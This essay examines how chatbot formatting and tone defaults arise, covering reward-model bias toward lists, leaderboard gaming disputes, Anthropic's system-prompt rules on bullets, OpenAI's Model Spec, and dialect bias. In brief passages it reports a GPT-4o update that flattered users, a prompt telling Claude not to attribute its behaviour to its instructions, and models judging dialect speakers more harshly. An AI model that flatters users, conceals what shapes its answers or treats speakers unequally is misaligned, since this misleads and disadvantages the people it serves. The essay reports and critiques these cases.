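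When Zhang and colleagues deleted every comparison that contained formatting, they lost 57 percent of their data and the reward model became less accurate. A better method trained the reward model to produce two scores, one for quality and one for formatting, and penalized it if the quality score rose or fell with the number of lists or bold words. This cut the preference for lists from 92.5 to 54 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. The method is similar to style control, but it changes the training itself.

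AI judges can make the problem worse, since developers often use them to produce preference data more cheaply. In the data that Zhang and colleagues examined, both GPT-4 and human voters favoured length, lists and bold text, but GPT-4 usually did so more strongly. It also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) found further evidence of this difference. It adjusted an AI judge's verdicts to estimate what they would have been if the answers had been equally long, and the judge's ranking of models then correlated more closely with Chatbot Arena's (0.98, up from 0.94). All this work used models that are now old, so it is better evidence of how assistants come to favour formatting than of how strongly they favour it today.

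### Private tests and the current rules

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private models that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4. They argued that when a company tests many variants and publishes only the best score, that score is partly luck. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, which the companies could use for training. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models also compete on the site, as the paper discloses.

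LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6 percent of contests against an equally good model, and said that this advantage fades as new votes come in.

New votes correct for luck, but not for taste. If voters particularly like the style of one of 27 variants, its advantage is real and will last. The operators see this as a benefit, and said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps developers suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing".

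The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a developer that wants a ranking before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. That requirement would have ruled out Meta's approach with Maverick. Developers can still test several private variants, and Arena shares conversations from those tests with them. They can also choose the system prompt for a public model's test, which could change the model's style without changing the model itself.

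Other leaderboards have adopted similar adjustments for style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also uses the Bradley-Terry model and controls for an answer's length, formatting and loading time. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta would be guided mainly by how people use its own products. Usage may be a better measure of what people want, but outsiders can't check it.

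### Bias or preference

LMSYS never treated style as mere noise, and there are good reasons not to. Headers help readers find the relevant part of an answer, and a longer answer may cover a case that a shorter one leaves out. If two answers have the same content, a vote for the one with bullet points reflects the voter's taste and can't be a mistake about the facts. A developer who ignored that vote would be putting its own taste ahead of the voter's.

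The argument for calling it a bias rests on votes that favored style over substance. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and AI models judge deliberately flawed answers, and those with factual errors sometimes did better than those that were too short or ungrammatical. A reporter for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* went through the published Maverick contests and was baffled by how consistently voters chose wordy and often incorrect answers, though the article gives no count. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a typical user finds an answer.

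A reasonable test is whether voters would change their minds if they learned more. Someone who chose the longer answer and then found out it was wrong would presumably want to change their vote, while someone who chose a list over an equally accurate paragraph would not. The coefficients can't distinguish between these two voters, but they do show that the risk is real, because in the example about leave, voters would still slightly favour the longer answer over one from a model 50 points stronger.

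Zuckerberg's remark that the rankings misled Meta is a different kind of evidence, because he was comparing votes with what people went on to use. He had an obvious motive to play down a ranking in which Meta's released model did badly, and he gave no figures. But Meta's assistant had almost a billion monthly users, so he was in a position to know. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion that spring, when it blamed an over-agreeable update to GPT-4o partly on relying on short-term approval.

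Most people who vote for long, structured answers probably do like them. Their votes are still weak evidence that such answers should be the default, because a vote records only that someone liked one answer on a first reading, when length can look like effort and headers can look like organisation. People also tend to favour familiar phrasing.

Voters can prefer an answer without understanding it. Suppose a chatbot explains a bad quarter in three bullet points: sales fell, the price went up, a competitor opened nearby. The list is easy to scan, but it doesn't show whether the price or the competitor caused the fall in sales. That would be harder to leave out of a paragraph. To find out which format works better, a leaderboard's operators would have to ask voters a question about the content after they read it. The better format might well be different for a reader in a hurry than for one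 who has to make a decision.

Liking an answer also doesn't mean wanting everyone to write that way. An employee might choose the memo version of a leave request because it will stand out in the manager's inbox, but it won't once all the other employees send memos too. The person voting on a draft is also usually its sender, and the manager who has to read it has no vote. If 58 percent of senders preferred the memo and 42 percent preferred the paragraph, a model trained to win votes would give nearly all of them the memo.

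## Anthropic's changing rules on bullet points in Claude

For more than a year and a half, Anthropic told its chatbot Claude to avoid bullet points unless users asked for them. In the summer of 2026 it relaxed the rule. Outsiders can follow the change in detail because Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's website and phone apps. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* that the company first released these prompts in August 2024, in versions dated 12 July.

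The rule probably worked against a habit that came from training. The research on reward models showed that raters tend to favour lists, and models trained on their judgements use more lists. Anthropic was trying to change its model's default behaviour without retraining it.

### The wording from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) contains the versions up to April 2026. The company has since given each model its own page. It translates these pages into several languages, but the prompts are in English.

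| Date of prompt | Model | When Claude may use lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | Sonnet 3.5, Opus 3, Haiku 3 | No rule |
| 22 October 2024 | Sonnet 3.5 | No limit, but rules on spacing and indentation |
| 22 November 2024 | Sonnet 3.5 | Only if the user "explicitly asks for a list" |
| Early 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | Rarely: Claude "avoids writing lists" |
| Autumn 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Not in reports, documents or explanations, unless the user asks |
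| April to June 2026 | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 | The same, with an exception where lists are "essential" |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | Where "they help with clarity" |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Where "they help with clarity", but not in personal chats |

The rules of October 2024 covered only typography, including the two spaces before a nested bullet. A month later Anthropic kept those rules in the prompt but also told Claude not to use bullet points unless asked. Claude was to write lists inside a sentence instead, as in "some things include: x, y, and z". A prompt for Haiku 3.5 has the same ban under the October date, but it also mentions a model from 2025, so Anthropic must have edited it later.

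By October 2025, Anthropic was telling Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that reports and explanations should "never include bullets, numbered lists, or excessive bolded text anywhere". The rule was still in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) on 28 May 2026 and in its *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) on 9 June. By then it had an exception for content so "multifaceted" that lists were "essential for clarity". The exception was hard to reconcile with "never", since a complicated report fell under both instructions.

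About six weeks later, Anthropic dropped the rule on reports. In the first version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), lists only have to "help with clarity", and that wording was unchanged in November. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has the same test and adds that Claude shouldn't use formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats. Anthropic had discouraged lists in such chats before, but now it explained why: "any kind of formatting lends a more formal and professional tone". In the strict prompts of 2026, Anthropic gave a comparable explanation only for refusals, where it thought avoiding bullets would "soften the blow".

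The change affects cases like the leave note. Under the strict rule, a note to a manager was arguably a document, so everyone who didn't ask for a list should have got the paragraph. Under the new rule, the model has to decide whether four facts are complicated enough for bullets. The prompt no longer settles this, so the format depends more on what raters rewarded during training.

### Why use a prompt instead of retraining

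Speed is the obvious reason to change the prompt rather than retrain the model. Anthropic revised the prompt for Opus 5 on 30 October 2026 and again on 9 November, while the model kept its name and presumably its training. Retraining takes much longer, and the developer then has to check that it hasn't made something else worse, as happened when Zhang and colleagues deleted formatted answers from their preference data. A bad prompt change is also easy to undo.

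A developer can also limit a prompt to one product. Other companies build Claude into their own software through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A shop that uses Claude to write product descriptions may want lists of features. If Anthropic trained Claude to avoid lists, it would impose its own app's style on the shop.

In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, the writer Drew Breunig (2026) compares some of these instructions to a "hot fix", an urgent repair to software already in use. His example is a new instruction to avoid the word "honestly". He supposes that Anthropic either found the habit hard to train out of the model or noticed it too late.

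The ban on lists lasted too long to be a quick fix. Anthropic released many models between November 2024 and June 2026 and could have trained any of them to write fewer lists. Perhaps it tried and the habit kept coming back. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model did until its developer told it to stop. Or perhaps Anthropic only wanted prose in its own apps. The prompts fit both explanations.

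In *evolution of claude system prompts*, the blogger jsynowiec included the list rule among those that had survived since 2024 and concluded that it had proved consistently useful. Survival is weak evidence of usefulness, because a rule can also last when nobody revisits it. One sentence of the rule contained a grammatical slip in the autumn of 2025 ("explanations, or unless the user explicitly asks"), and nearly the same slip remained in April 2026.

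A single prompt has to suit everyone who uses the app, so it accumulates special cases, as Breunig points out. Models may also follow instructions too literally. Anthropic used to tell Claude how many web searches to run for each kind of question, but for Fable 5.1 it replaced the numbers with a short principle about balancing efficiency and quality. Breunig suspects Claude had been following the numbers too rigidly. If so, it may have followed "never include bullets" too rigidly as well.

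### Where the prompt does not apply

Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the published prompts do not apply to the API. They also don't cover Claude Code, a tool for programmers, or Claude Cowork, which does office tasks. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, regrets that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for those products.

Even for the app, the published text is incomplete. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a feature for ending abusive conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentioned. The model's reply described detailed rules for the feature and attributed them to a separate block of instructions. A model's account of its own prompt isn't fully reliable, and Fable 5.1 could have learned the rules in training. But Anthropic may well give Claude other style instructions that outsiders can't see.

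Claude therefore has at least two default output styles. People who use the app get the trained style as modified by Anthropic's prompt. A company that uses the API and gives no instructions about style gets the trained style alone, and passes it on to customers who may not know they are reading Claude's writing. Researchers who test a model through the API also measure the trained style, so their results may not describe what app users see.

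### Lists without the bullets

Breunig calls Fable 5 and Opus 5 "terrible writers" that "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", meaning that they pack curt points into dense paragraphs. He blames this partly on a prompt that discouraged bullets without explaining why.

This is one commentator's impression, and he gives no examples or counts. Still, it is easy to see how it could happen. Take the earlier example of a bad quarter, and say that the business is a shop. A model that likes lists might write:

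> - Sales fell 8 percent.
> - The price went up in April.
> - A competitor opened nearby in June.

If it has to avoid bullets, the easiest solution is to remove them:

> Sales fell 8 percent. The price went up in April. A competitor opened nearby in June.

This is now a paragraph, but it explains no more than the list did. A better answer would connect the facts:

> Sales fell 8 percent, probably because the price went up in April. Most of the drop came before the competitor opened in June.

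To explain a fall in sales in connected prose, the model has to work out when sales fell and what the timing implies about the cause. It can follow a rule against bullets without doing this. Anthropic's suggested replacement, "some things include: x, y, and z", is still a list. A developer can check for bullets much more easily than for properly connected points, so a rule is more likely to target bullets. Similarly, scientists seem to have deleted the best-known AI words, such as "delve", while less familiar ones kept spreading.

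Breunig's explanation fits Fable 5 better than Opus 5. Anthropic had already relaxed the rule in the earliest prompt it published for Opus 5, so if both models write this way, something besides the ban must be responsible. It could be training or pressure to be brief. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic asks for answers that are "focused, brief, and concise", and words like "because" and "although" are easy to cut.

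Anthropic seems to have noticed a similar problem. On 30 October, three months after allowing Opus 5 to use more lists, it told the model to write "plainly, the way a knowledgeable person would talk" and to prefer "short, direct sentences over compressed or clever phrasing". This suggests that allowing more lists had not fixed the prose.

The same revision also bans several visible habits, including asides between em dashes and the "not X, but Y" construction. Bestvater and colleagues had found that em dashes and a closely related construction were becoming more common on the web. These bans could have the same problem as the ban on bullets, because a model can avoid the words "not X, but Y" and still bring up a view that nobody holds in order to reject it.

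Anyone with API access could test Breunig's theory by giving one model the same questions with and without the old rule, then asking readers who don't know which is which to judge how well the points in each answer connect. If the answers written under the rule were no worse, the cause would more likely be training.

### What lists and prose do for readers

Lists help people who are scanning. Usability specialists have recommended them for web pages since the 1990s, because many visitors look over a page before deciding what to read. Line breaks make it easy to jump between items, which suits someone following a recipe or comparing five hotels. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic also mentions a person's need to "quickly scan" an answer for its most important part.

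The effect on memory is harder to predict. A numbered list shows readers how many points there are, so they may notice when they have forgotten one. But psychologists who study reading have generally found that people remember events better when they understand how one led to another, and lists often leave out those connections. The three bullets about the shop might be easier to memorise for a meeting that afternoon, while the connected paragraph might leave a manager with a better idea of what went wrong.

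Prose should have the biggest advantage over bullet points when readers need to follow an argument. If a report says that sales fell because the price went up, a reader can question that, for example by asking whether sales also fell at branches that kept the old price. Listing the price rise and the fall in sales as separate bullets does not claim that one caused the other, so there is less to question. A reader who knows the business may infer the connection, but a newcomer may not realise that one is missing.

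The evidence for applying any of this to chatbots is thin, especially for arguments. Web pages differ from answers to a question the reader has just asked. The effect of layout is also hard to isolate, because lists and paragraphs usually differ in content, as they do in the shop examples. A fair experiment would present the same facts and explanations in both layouts and measure how quickly people found a fact, what they remembered a week later, and whether they could explain the cause.

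Anthropic cites no research on readers in its prompts, either for the ban or for relaxing it. Its new test, whether lists "help with clarity", treats clarity as a single quality. But a list could make the facts about a shop easier to find and the reason for its bad quarter harder to understand. Deciding which of those effects matters more is a value judgment.

### Product taste or concern about influence

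In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document describing the character and values it wants the model to have. The company uses the constitution in training and intends its other guidance to be consistent with it. Under the constitution, many of Claude's behaviours are defaults that apply when nobody has given other instructions. Users and the companies building on Claude can adjust these defaults within limits.

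In the constitution, Anthropic also points out that Claude differs from a human professional because it talks to so many people, and because all copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set by training. The copies therefore tend to make the same choices, and a consistent mistake adds up. Anthropic also worries that if Claude nudged people towards its own views, it could affect society far more than one person doing the same. In a passage on pluralism, Anthropic asks Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of "flattening the world's diversity".

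The reasoning in these passages about views, values and ways of life also applies to layout, though none of them mentions bullet points. A system prompt gives every copy of Claude in the app the same instruction at once, and in 2024 Anthropic told Claude to follow its prompt in every language, so an English-speaking team's idea of a good report could shape answers in Hindi or Icelandic.

The formatting rules show little sign of this concern. Anthropic's stated reasons concern clarity and tone, not variety or the effect of millions of people reading the same kind of answer. The dates don't suggest a connection either. The ban was more than a year old when the constitution appeared, and it stayed in force for about another six months. Anthropic gave no reason in the prompts when it relaxed the ban, so outsiders have to guess at the motive. Breunig also had to guess at the reason for another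 change in the Fable 5.1 prompt, the removal of an instruction not to encourage people to keep talking to Claude. He wondered whether the instruction had made conversations end too abruptly or had reduced use of the product.

Some evidence points the other way. Users could ask for a list even under the ban, and Claude's apps let them save formatting preferences. The new rule for personal chats adapts the style to the situation, allowing lists where they help and including a reason for the exception. This is closer than the ban was to another part of the constitution, in which Anthropic says that it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules and tries to explain the rules it does set.

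An instruction from May 2026 fits the constitution less well. In the prompt for Opus 4.8, Anthropic told Claude not to attribute its behaviour to its system prompt, reasoning that users can't see the prompt and would find mentions of it confusing. A user who asked why Claude had avoided bullets was therefore less likely to learn that Anthropic had told it to. People find it harder to treat a default as one option among several if they don't know that someone chose it. The November prompt for Opus 5 doesn't include the instruction.

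A different rule on bullets probably couldn't do much for diversity either. In Thejaswi and colleagues' equations for people who share a chatbot, the gap between two writers shrinks by the same proportion whatever the chatbot's style. If people copied both equally, giving everyone paragraphs would make their writing as uniform as giving everyone bullets. The Fable 5.1 rule varies the style between kinds of conversation, but two people who ask for the same report under the same settings should still get much the same layout.

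The ban may have added some variety in a different way. If other chatbots favour lists, a Claude that writes in prose shows people another example of what a good answer can look like, and Anthropic may have made Claude more like its competitors by relaxing the rule. The effect was probably small, since fewer than one in ten American adults told Pew that they used Claude, and nothing in the prompts suggests that Anthropic intended it. The rules seem mainly to reflect Anthropic's changing taste in what reads well in its own app.

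## OpenAI's Model Spec and the case for a neutral professional tone

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave both in ChatGPT and in other companies' software, whereas Anthropic's rules on bullet points applied only in Anthropic's own apps. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec. In the version dated 27 October 2025, the default tone was that of a professional colleague (OpenAI, 2025).

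OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the Spec around five values. The new version also "retires much of the detailed style guidance", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The way OpenAI ranks instructions has barely changed. The older style rules are still useful as a detailed attempt to describe a good default tone.

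### Who can override what

The Model Spec gives each instruction one of five levels of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model follows the one with the higher level, or the later one if both are at the same level. OpenAI's defaults are spread across the levels, and the level of each default determines how easily people can change it. The examples in the table are from the October 2025 version.

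| Level | Main source | What can override it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root | OpenAI | Nothing | Judge similar cases by the same standards |
| System | OpenAI | Root rules and OpenAI's system messages | Speak only in the preset voice |
| Developer | Companies using the API | Anything above | Discuss only recipes |
| User | The person chatting, plus some OpenAI defaults | An explicit instruction | Stay objective |
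| Guideline | OpenAI | An explicit instruction or the context | Sound professional |

Suppose a firm builds an office assistant on OpenAI's API and tells it to write formally, and an employee asks it for a chatty leave request. Under the Model Spec, the firm's instruction outranks the employee's, so the note should be formal. In ChatGPT, no firm's instruction applies, so the employee's request overrides the professional default. The employee may not have to ask for a chatty style, because the default is a guideline, which cues such as the subject or tone of the message can override. OpenAI's example was a request to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

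Objectivity is harder to change than tone. If the employee angrily asks whether the firm's leave policy is fair, the anger alone shouldn't make the model take the employee's side; the employee has to ask for that. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are anchors for trust and "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Requiring an explicit request means the person who changes the default knows they have changed it. Tone can change more freely, presumably because people notice a wrong tone and can correct it in a sentence, while they may never notice that an answer favours what they already believed.

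The line between style and objectivity was less clear in practice. Six rules in the style section were at the user level, including those on being curious, optimistic and sensible about the length of a reply. If the rules are read literally, a gloomy message could make the model less warm but not less optimistic. Probably no one at OpenAI intended this.

### A colleague, but a cheerful one

Under the rule on clarity, answers should be succinct and well organised, with correct spelling and grammar and no clichés or purple prose. The model should answer "What is the capital of France?" with a sentence naming Paris rather than a paragraph of facts about French culture. OpenAI wanted it to use bold text and bullet points "judiciously", to help people scan. This was much looser than Anthropic's ban at the time, and it left the model to decide how much formatting to use. OpenAI was apparently unhappy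 with some of those decisions. In May 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it retuned GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses".

OpenAI's rule on professionalism required the model to be courteous but not stuffy, and not to assume closeness with the user. The test was whether the user could show the reply to a coworker, teacher or doctor. A separate rule called for warmth, including some humour, without "therapy speak". In one example, where a user dreaded Monday, OpenAI approved a reply that suggested planning a good coffee and rejected one that called for an "epic breakfast".

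The default tone in OpenAI's Model Spec wasn't neutral, and OpenAI didn't describe it that way. In one example, a user asks how two apps can agree on a secret key over an open network. OpenAI marked an accurate explanation as a violation because its tone was dry, though many engineers would prefer it. It also rejected a gushing version and approved one that opened with "That's the clever part!" In its rule on optimism, OpenAI told the model to draw inspiration from how technology had "consistently created more opportunities, abundance, and potential for growth". OpenAI listed this rule under style, but it expresses a view about history, and plenty of historians would dispute the word "consistently".

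### "Hello" and "yooooooooo"

Two short examples show how the professional default was supposed to work. For a user who types "Hello," OpenAI approved the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and rejected "Yo! What's up?" with a grinning emoji. For a user who types "yooooooooo," it approved the casual reply and rejected the formal one.

OpenAI labelled the first example as assuming a professional environment. That assumption is defensible because an emoji could embarrass someone who is sharing a screen with a client, while a stiff greeting would only slightly disappoint someone who wanted a chat. But the capital letter and full stop in the example already suggest a fairly formal writer. A bare "hi" would have been a better test of what the model should do with no cue at all.

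The second example assumes that people want replies in the tone they use. This is almost certainly true of "yooooooooo", which has no content except its tone. It is less clear for a message like "yo can u ask my boss for a week off". The user may enjoy a casual reply from ChatGPT but still need a formal email, because the boss will read it. A rule that matches tone to the request needs some way to distinguish the user's tone from the tone that suits the reader.

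Dialect makes this harder still. Someone in Lagos might open with "How far?", which is a greeting there. A model could take it as casual and answer in the same tone, or treat it as the person's ordinary English and reply in its own. OpenAI's rules could support either reply. Casual wording was enough to change the tone of a written answer, but in voice conversations the model was not to change its accent unless the user explicitly asked. It broke the rules if it slipped into a Nepalese accent when asked about Mount Everest, or if it guessed a user's culture from their traditional dress and recommended recipes from that culture. OpenAI seems to have thought it friendly to copy a user's mood but presumptuous to copy their identity. That distinction is sensible, but in writing the same word can be a sign of both.

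### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI made few changes to the style rules between October 2025 and October 2026. In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18. On 18 August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false premises, added a section on being clear about what they can and can't do, and removed advice meant for models that could not reason before answering. That advice probably included an exception to the rule on direct answers that let older models work through a hard problem before giving their conclusion.

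The October 2026 revision was much larger. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI dropped most of the style rules and now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant". OpenAI also added passages on how GPT should use context, including memories of earlier conversations, and on following relevant social and professional norms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that context can still override guidelines, while overriding user-level rules still requires an explicit instruction. He objected to how OpenAI described the cuts, because the old style section included rules called "love humanity" and "be curious", and he does not consider loving humanity a matter of style.

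He wanted OpenAI to promote those rules, while someone who distrusted the rule on optimism might have wanted it removed years ago. Both would object to calling a value "style", because that makes it easier to add or remove the value without an argument.

OpenAI had partly explained such cuts in March, when it wrote that some rules only made up for the limits of weaker models. A capable model may not need to be told that Paris is a good answer to a question about the capital of France. But in the same post OpenAI argued that intelligence alone can't settle choices that depend on values, and that a public text helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". Both points apply to tone. Under the old rules, a user who found ChatGPT too chirpy could point to the example about the epic breakfast. Now that the Spec has less detail, users will find it harder to show that a reply is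 wrong by OpenAI's own standards.

The instruction to follow social norms also leaves open whose norms to follow. When a written rule is less specific, the model's behavior depends more on what it learned from its raters, as with Anthropic's looser rule on lists.

### What the evaluations measure

OpenAI tests its models against the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 short conversations that cover 225 separate requirements, including ones about tone and personality. In one conversation, a user asks for three haiku from a bot that its developer has restricted to a single haiku per reply, and the model complies if it writes only one.

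Researchers at OpenAI wrote the conversations with help from models such as GPT-5 and checked each one by hand. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Spec, the conversation and a short note on what would count as compliance. It scores the reply from 1 to 7 five times, and the median is the final score. A final score of 6 or 7 is a pass.

GPT-4o passed 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. GPT-5 Thinking did best in almost every section of the Spec, at least ten points ahead of GPT-4o. It was also the grader, so it gave the highest score to its own answers. That may be a coincidence, and the researchers checked the grading notes against human labels on invented replies, but a grader from another company would have been more convincing. Guo and Wolfe also caution that some of the improvement comes from holding old models to newer rules.

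Their discussion gives no separate figure for style, and a precise one would be hard to get from so few conversations. The 596 conversations cover 225 requirements, an average of between two and three each. If 60 conversations concerned style and a model passed 87 percent of them, the margin of error would be about eight or nine points either way, which could easily hide differences between models.

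More importantly, the test measures how closely a model follows OpenAI's taste. Under the old rules, a model explaining encryption would have failed without the approved touch of enthusiasm. The score doesn't measure whether readers in Lagos or Glasgow would find a dry or an enthusiastic tone natural.

Other evidence suggests that models have broken a stricter rule. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI told its models that when they edit or translate a text, they should change only what the user asked them to. This was a user-level rule, so context couldn't override it. Yet when Abdulhai and colleagues asked three models, including GPT-5-mini, for minimal edits to student essays, all three cut large numbers of pronouns. OpenAI has always said that its models don't fully follow the Spec.

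### Reasons to want a neutral default

OpenAI argues for defaults mainly because they make a model's behavior predictable. A model usually has no information about who will read an email or what happened before the user started typing. If its tone varied each time, people would have to write instructions for every request or put up with surprises. Predictability matters most to companies that build on the API, because a change of tone can annoy all their customers at once.

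Predictability is a reason to keep a default stable, though, and any style could be a stable default. OpenAI also hasn't kept its default very stable. Its release notes record five changes to the tone or style of ChatGPT's everyday models between January and May 2026, but no changes to the Spec in that period.

A better argument for a plain professional tone is that it gives people access to a style they may not have learned. Linguists call the variety of a language that schools and employers reward the prestige variety. People who didn't grow up with it pay for tutors or lose out on jobs. With a chatbot, a cleaner who needs to dispute a bill can now send a letter that reads like a solicitor's. In the American complaints data, AI text was slightly more common in areas with fewer graduates, which is consistent with people using chatbots this way.

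Some of the best evidence for this argument comes from speakers of stigmatised varieties of English. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues had 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang answer questions with help from a chatbot, which wrote either in standard American English or in the participant's own variety. Both groups relied more on the standard version, and the speakers of African American English also trusted it more and preferred it.

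Participants may have had this preference because they wanted standard English from a tool, or because they disliked a clumsy imitation of how they speak. They may also have absorbed the idea that standard English sounds more knowledgeable, in which case their preference comes partly from the prejudice that critics complain about. Even then, a developer would need a very good reason to overrule it.

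The last argument for a plain default is that a company whose chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people shouldn't use that power to spread its own idea of wit. OpenAI wrote that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". It meant this as a defence of objectivity on moral and political questions, but one could say the same of style. A plain default gives people less to imitate. It can still spread, though, and readers are less likely to notice when it does, as the rise of "these" in scientific abstracts suggests.

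### Whose English counts as neutral

The linguists James and Lesley Milroy set out the classic objection in *Authority in Language* (1985). They describe standardisation as the suppression of optional variation. English speakers understand "I did it" and "I done it" equally well, but schools and publishers accept only the first. Nobody speaks the standard perfectly, so the Milroys treat it as an idea that people approximate. They use the term "standard-language ideology" for the belief that this one form is correct and the rest are mistakes. They point out that people who would never openly discriminate by race or class often feel free to discriminate by grammar.

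On this view, a "neutral professional tone" is one group's style, though people have forgotten where it came from. OpenAI's test fits this description well, since a reply was suitable if a user could show it to a teacher or a doctor. The people who already set the standard in schools and clinics therefore also set it for the chatbot. Requiring "correct" grammar also depends on a prior choice about which grammar counts as correct.

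The Milroys saw some use in standards. Uniform spelling and grammar make it easier to write to strangers far away, which is a large part of what people use chatbots for. But the Milroys objected to treating a convenient convention as a measure of intelligence or worth.

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested how OpenAI's models respond to texts by native speakers of ten varieties of English. Two were standard American and standard British, and the other eight included African American, Indian, Jamaican, Nigerian and Scottish English. GPT-3.5 kept far more features of standard American English in its replies than of any other variety except standard British, and it usually answered British spelling with American spelling.

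Native speakers of each variety then rated the replies to it. Compared with replies to the two standard varieties, those to the other eight scored 19 percent worse on stereotyping, 25 percent worse on demeaning content, 15 percent worse on condescension and 9 percent worse on comprehension. The models are old, and because each variety had different raters, part of the gap could reflect how different groups use a rating scale.

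When the researchers asked the models to imitate the writer's variety, the replies showed less understanding and more stereotyping. GPT-4's replies were friendlier than GPT-3.5's and showed more understanding, but they also stereotyped more. At least in those models, telling the chatbot to mirror the user would have led to a different kind of disrespect.

Later studies tested how models judge speakers instead of how they reply to them. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed language models, including GPT-4, statements in African American English and in standard English and asked about the speakers. The models matched the African American English speakers with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, they convicted about 69 percent of African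 American English speakers and 62 percent of standard English speakers. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui and colleagues, 2025) found similar prejudice against seven regional dialects in every model tested. The prejudice was stronger when the researchers told the model that someone spoke a dialect than when they showed it the dialect.

These findings support two complaints that need different remedies. The first is that the model answers everyone in standard English. The access argument partly addresses this. The second is that the model understands some people less well, or talks down to them, because of how they write. No argument for a neutral default excuses this treatment, because it isn't neutral by any definition. A developer could fix it and still have the model reply to everyone in the same plain English.

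### Can a style be approximately neutral?

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Fisher, Appel and colleagues accept that AI can't be perfectly neutral on political content, because training data, design choices and users' expectations all carry some bias. But they borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to get closer to it. For example, a model can decline to answer, present several reasonable views, be open about its slant, or treat all users and viewpoints by the same rules. Another way is for society to rely on having many models with different leanings.

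Some of this doesn't carry over to style. A model can decline to say which party is better, but everything it writes has a tone, including a refusal. It can present two views on tax in one answer, but it has to choose a single register for an email. It could offer two drafts, which would suit a leave request but would be tiresome for a question about the weather. Facts also limit how far an answer to a political question can drift, but they can't establish that "Hello" is a better greeting than "Yo".

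It is also unclear what a half-neutral style would be halfway between. A developer might ask two groups of readers whether they find each of three styles acceptable.

| Style | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memo | 90% | 50% |
| Chatty paragraph | 60% | 85% |
| Plain paragraph | 78% | 75% |

If the groups are the same size, the plain paragraph has the highest average, at 76.5 percent. If nine readers in ten belong to group A, the memo has the highest average, at 86 percent, although half of group B dislikes it. A developer who cares most about the less satisfied group would choose the plain paragraph in both cases. Maximizing the average and favoring the less satisfied group are both defensible interpretations of "approximately neutral". Choosing between them requires a value judgment, but the developer can at least state it openly, and outsiders can check the numbers. The experiment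 with Indian and American writers suggests why the weighting matters, since the developer may be much closer to one group than to the other.

Of the Spec's principles, equal treatment applies best to style. The October 2025 version included an example in which two students, Mike and Maria, submit the same proof and must get the same mark. Someone could test dialect the same way by asking a question in standard English and in Nigerian English, then comparing how accurate, detailed and polite the answers are. The tone may reasonably differ, but if the model gives one speaker better help, it isn't neutral, regardless of its tone.

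There is also a good case for letting a casual message change the greeting but not the depth of the answer. OpenAI let tone vary with context because this seemed harmless compared with letting the facts vary. But for someone who writes in a stigmatised variety of a language, a change in tone can mean a simpler or patronising explanation, and they will rarely see the answer another user would have got.

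A chatbot can also be open about its default here with little effort. When someone writes to it in Jamaican English, it could answer in plain standard English and mention once that it can write differently if they'd like. This avoids guessing at the user's identity and tells them that standard English was a choice. The offer would work less well if the model then produced a caricature, so a developer should have speakers of the variety check the imitation before the model offers it.

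## ChatGPT's default personality and the turn to user settings

In 2025 OpenAI had to reverse two changes to ChatGPT. An April update made its main model too agreeable, and in August many users found that model's replacement too cold. OpenAI has since given users more ways to choose a style, and it continues to change the default for those who don't choose one.

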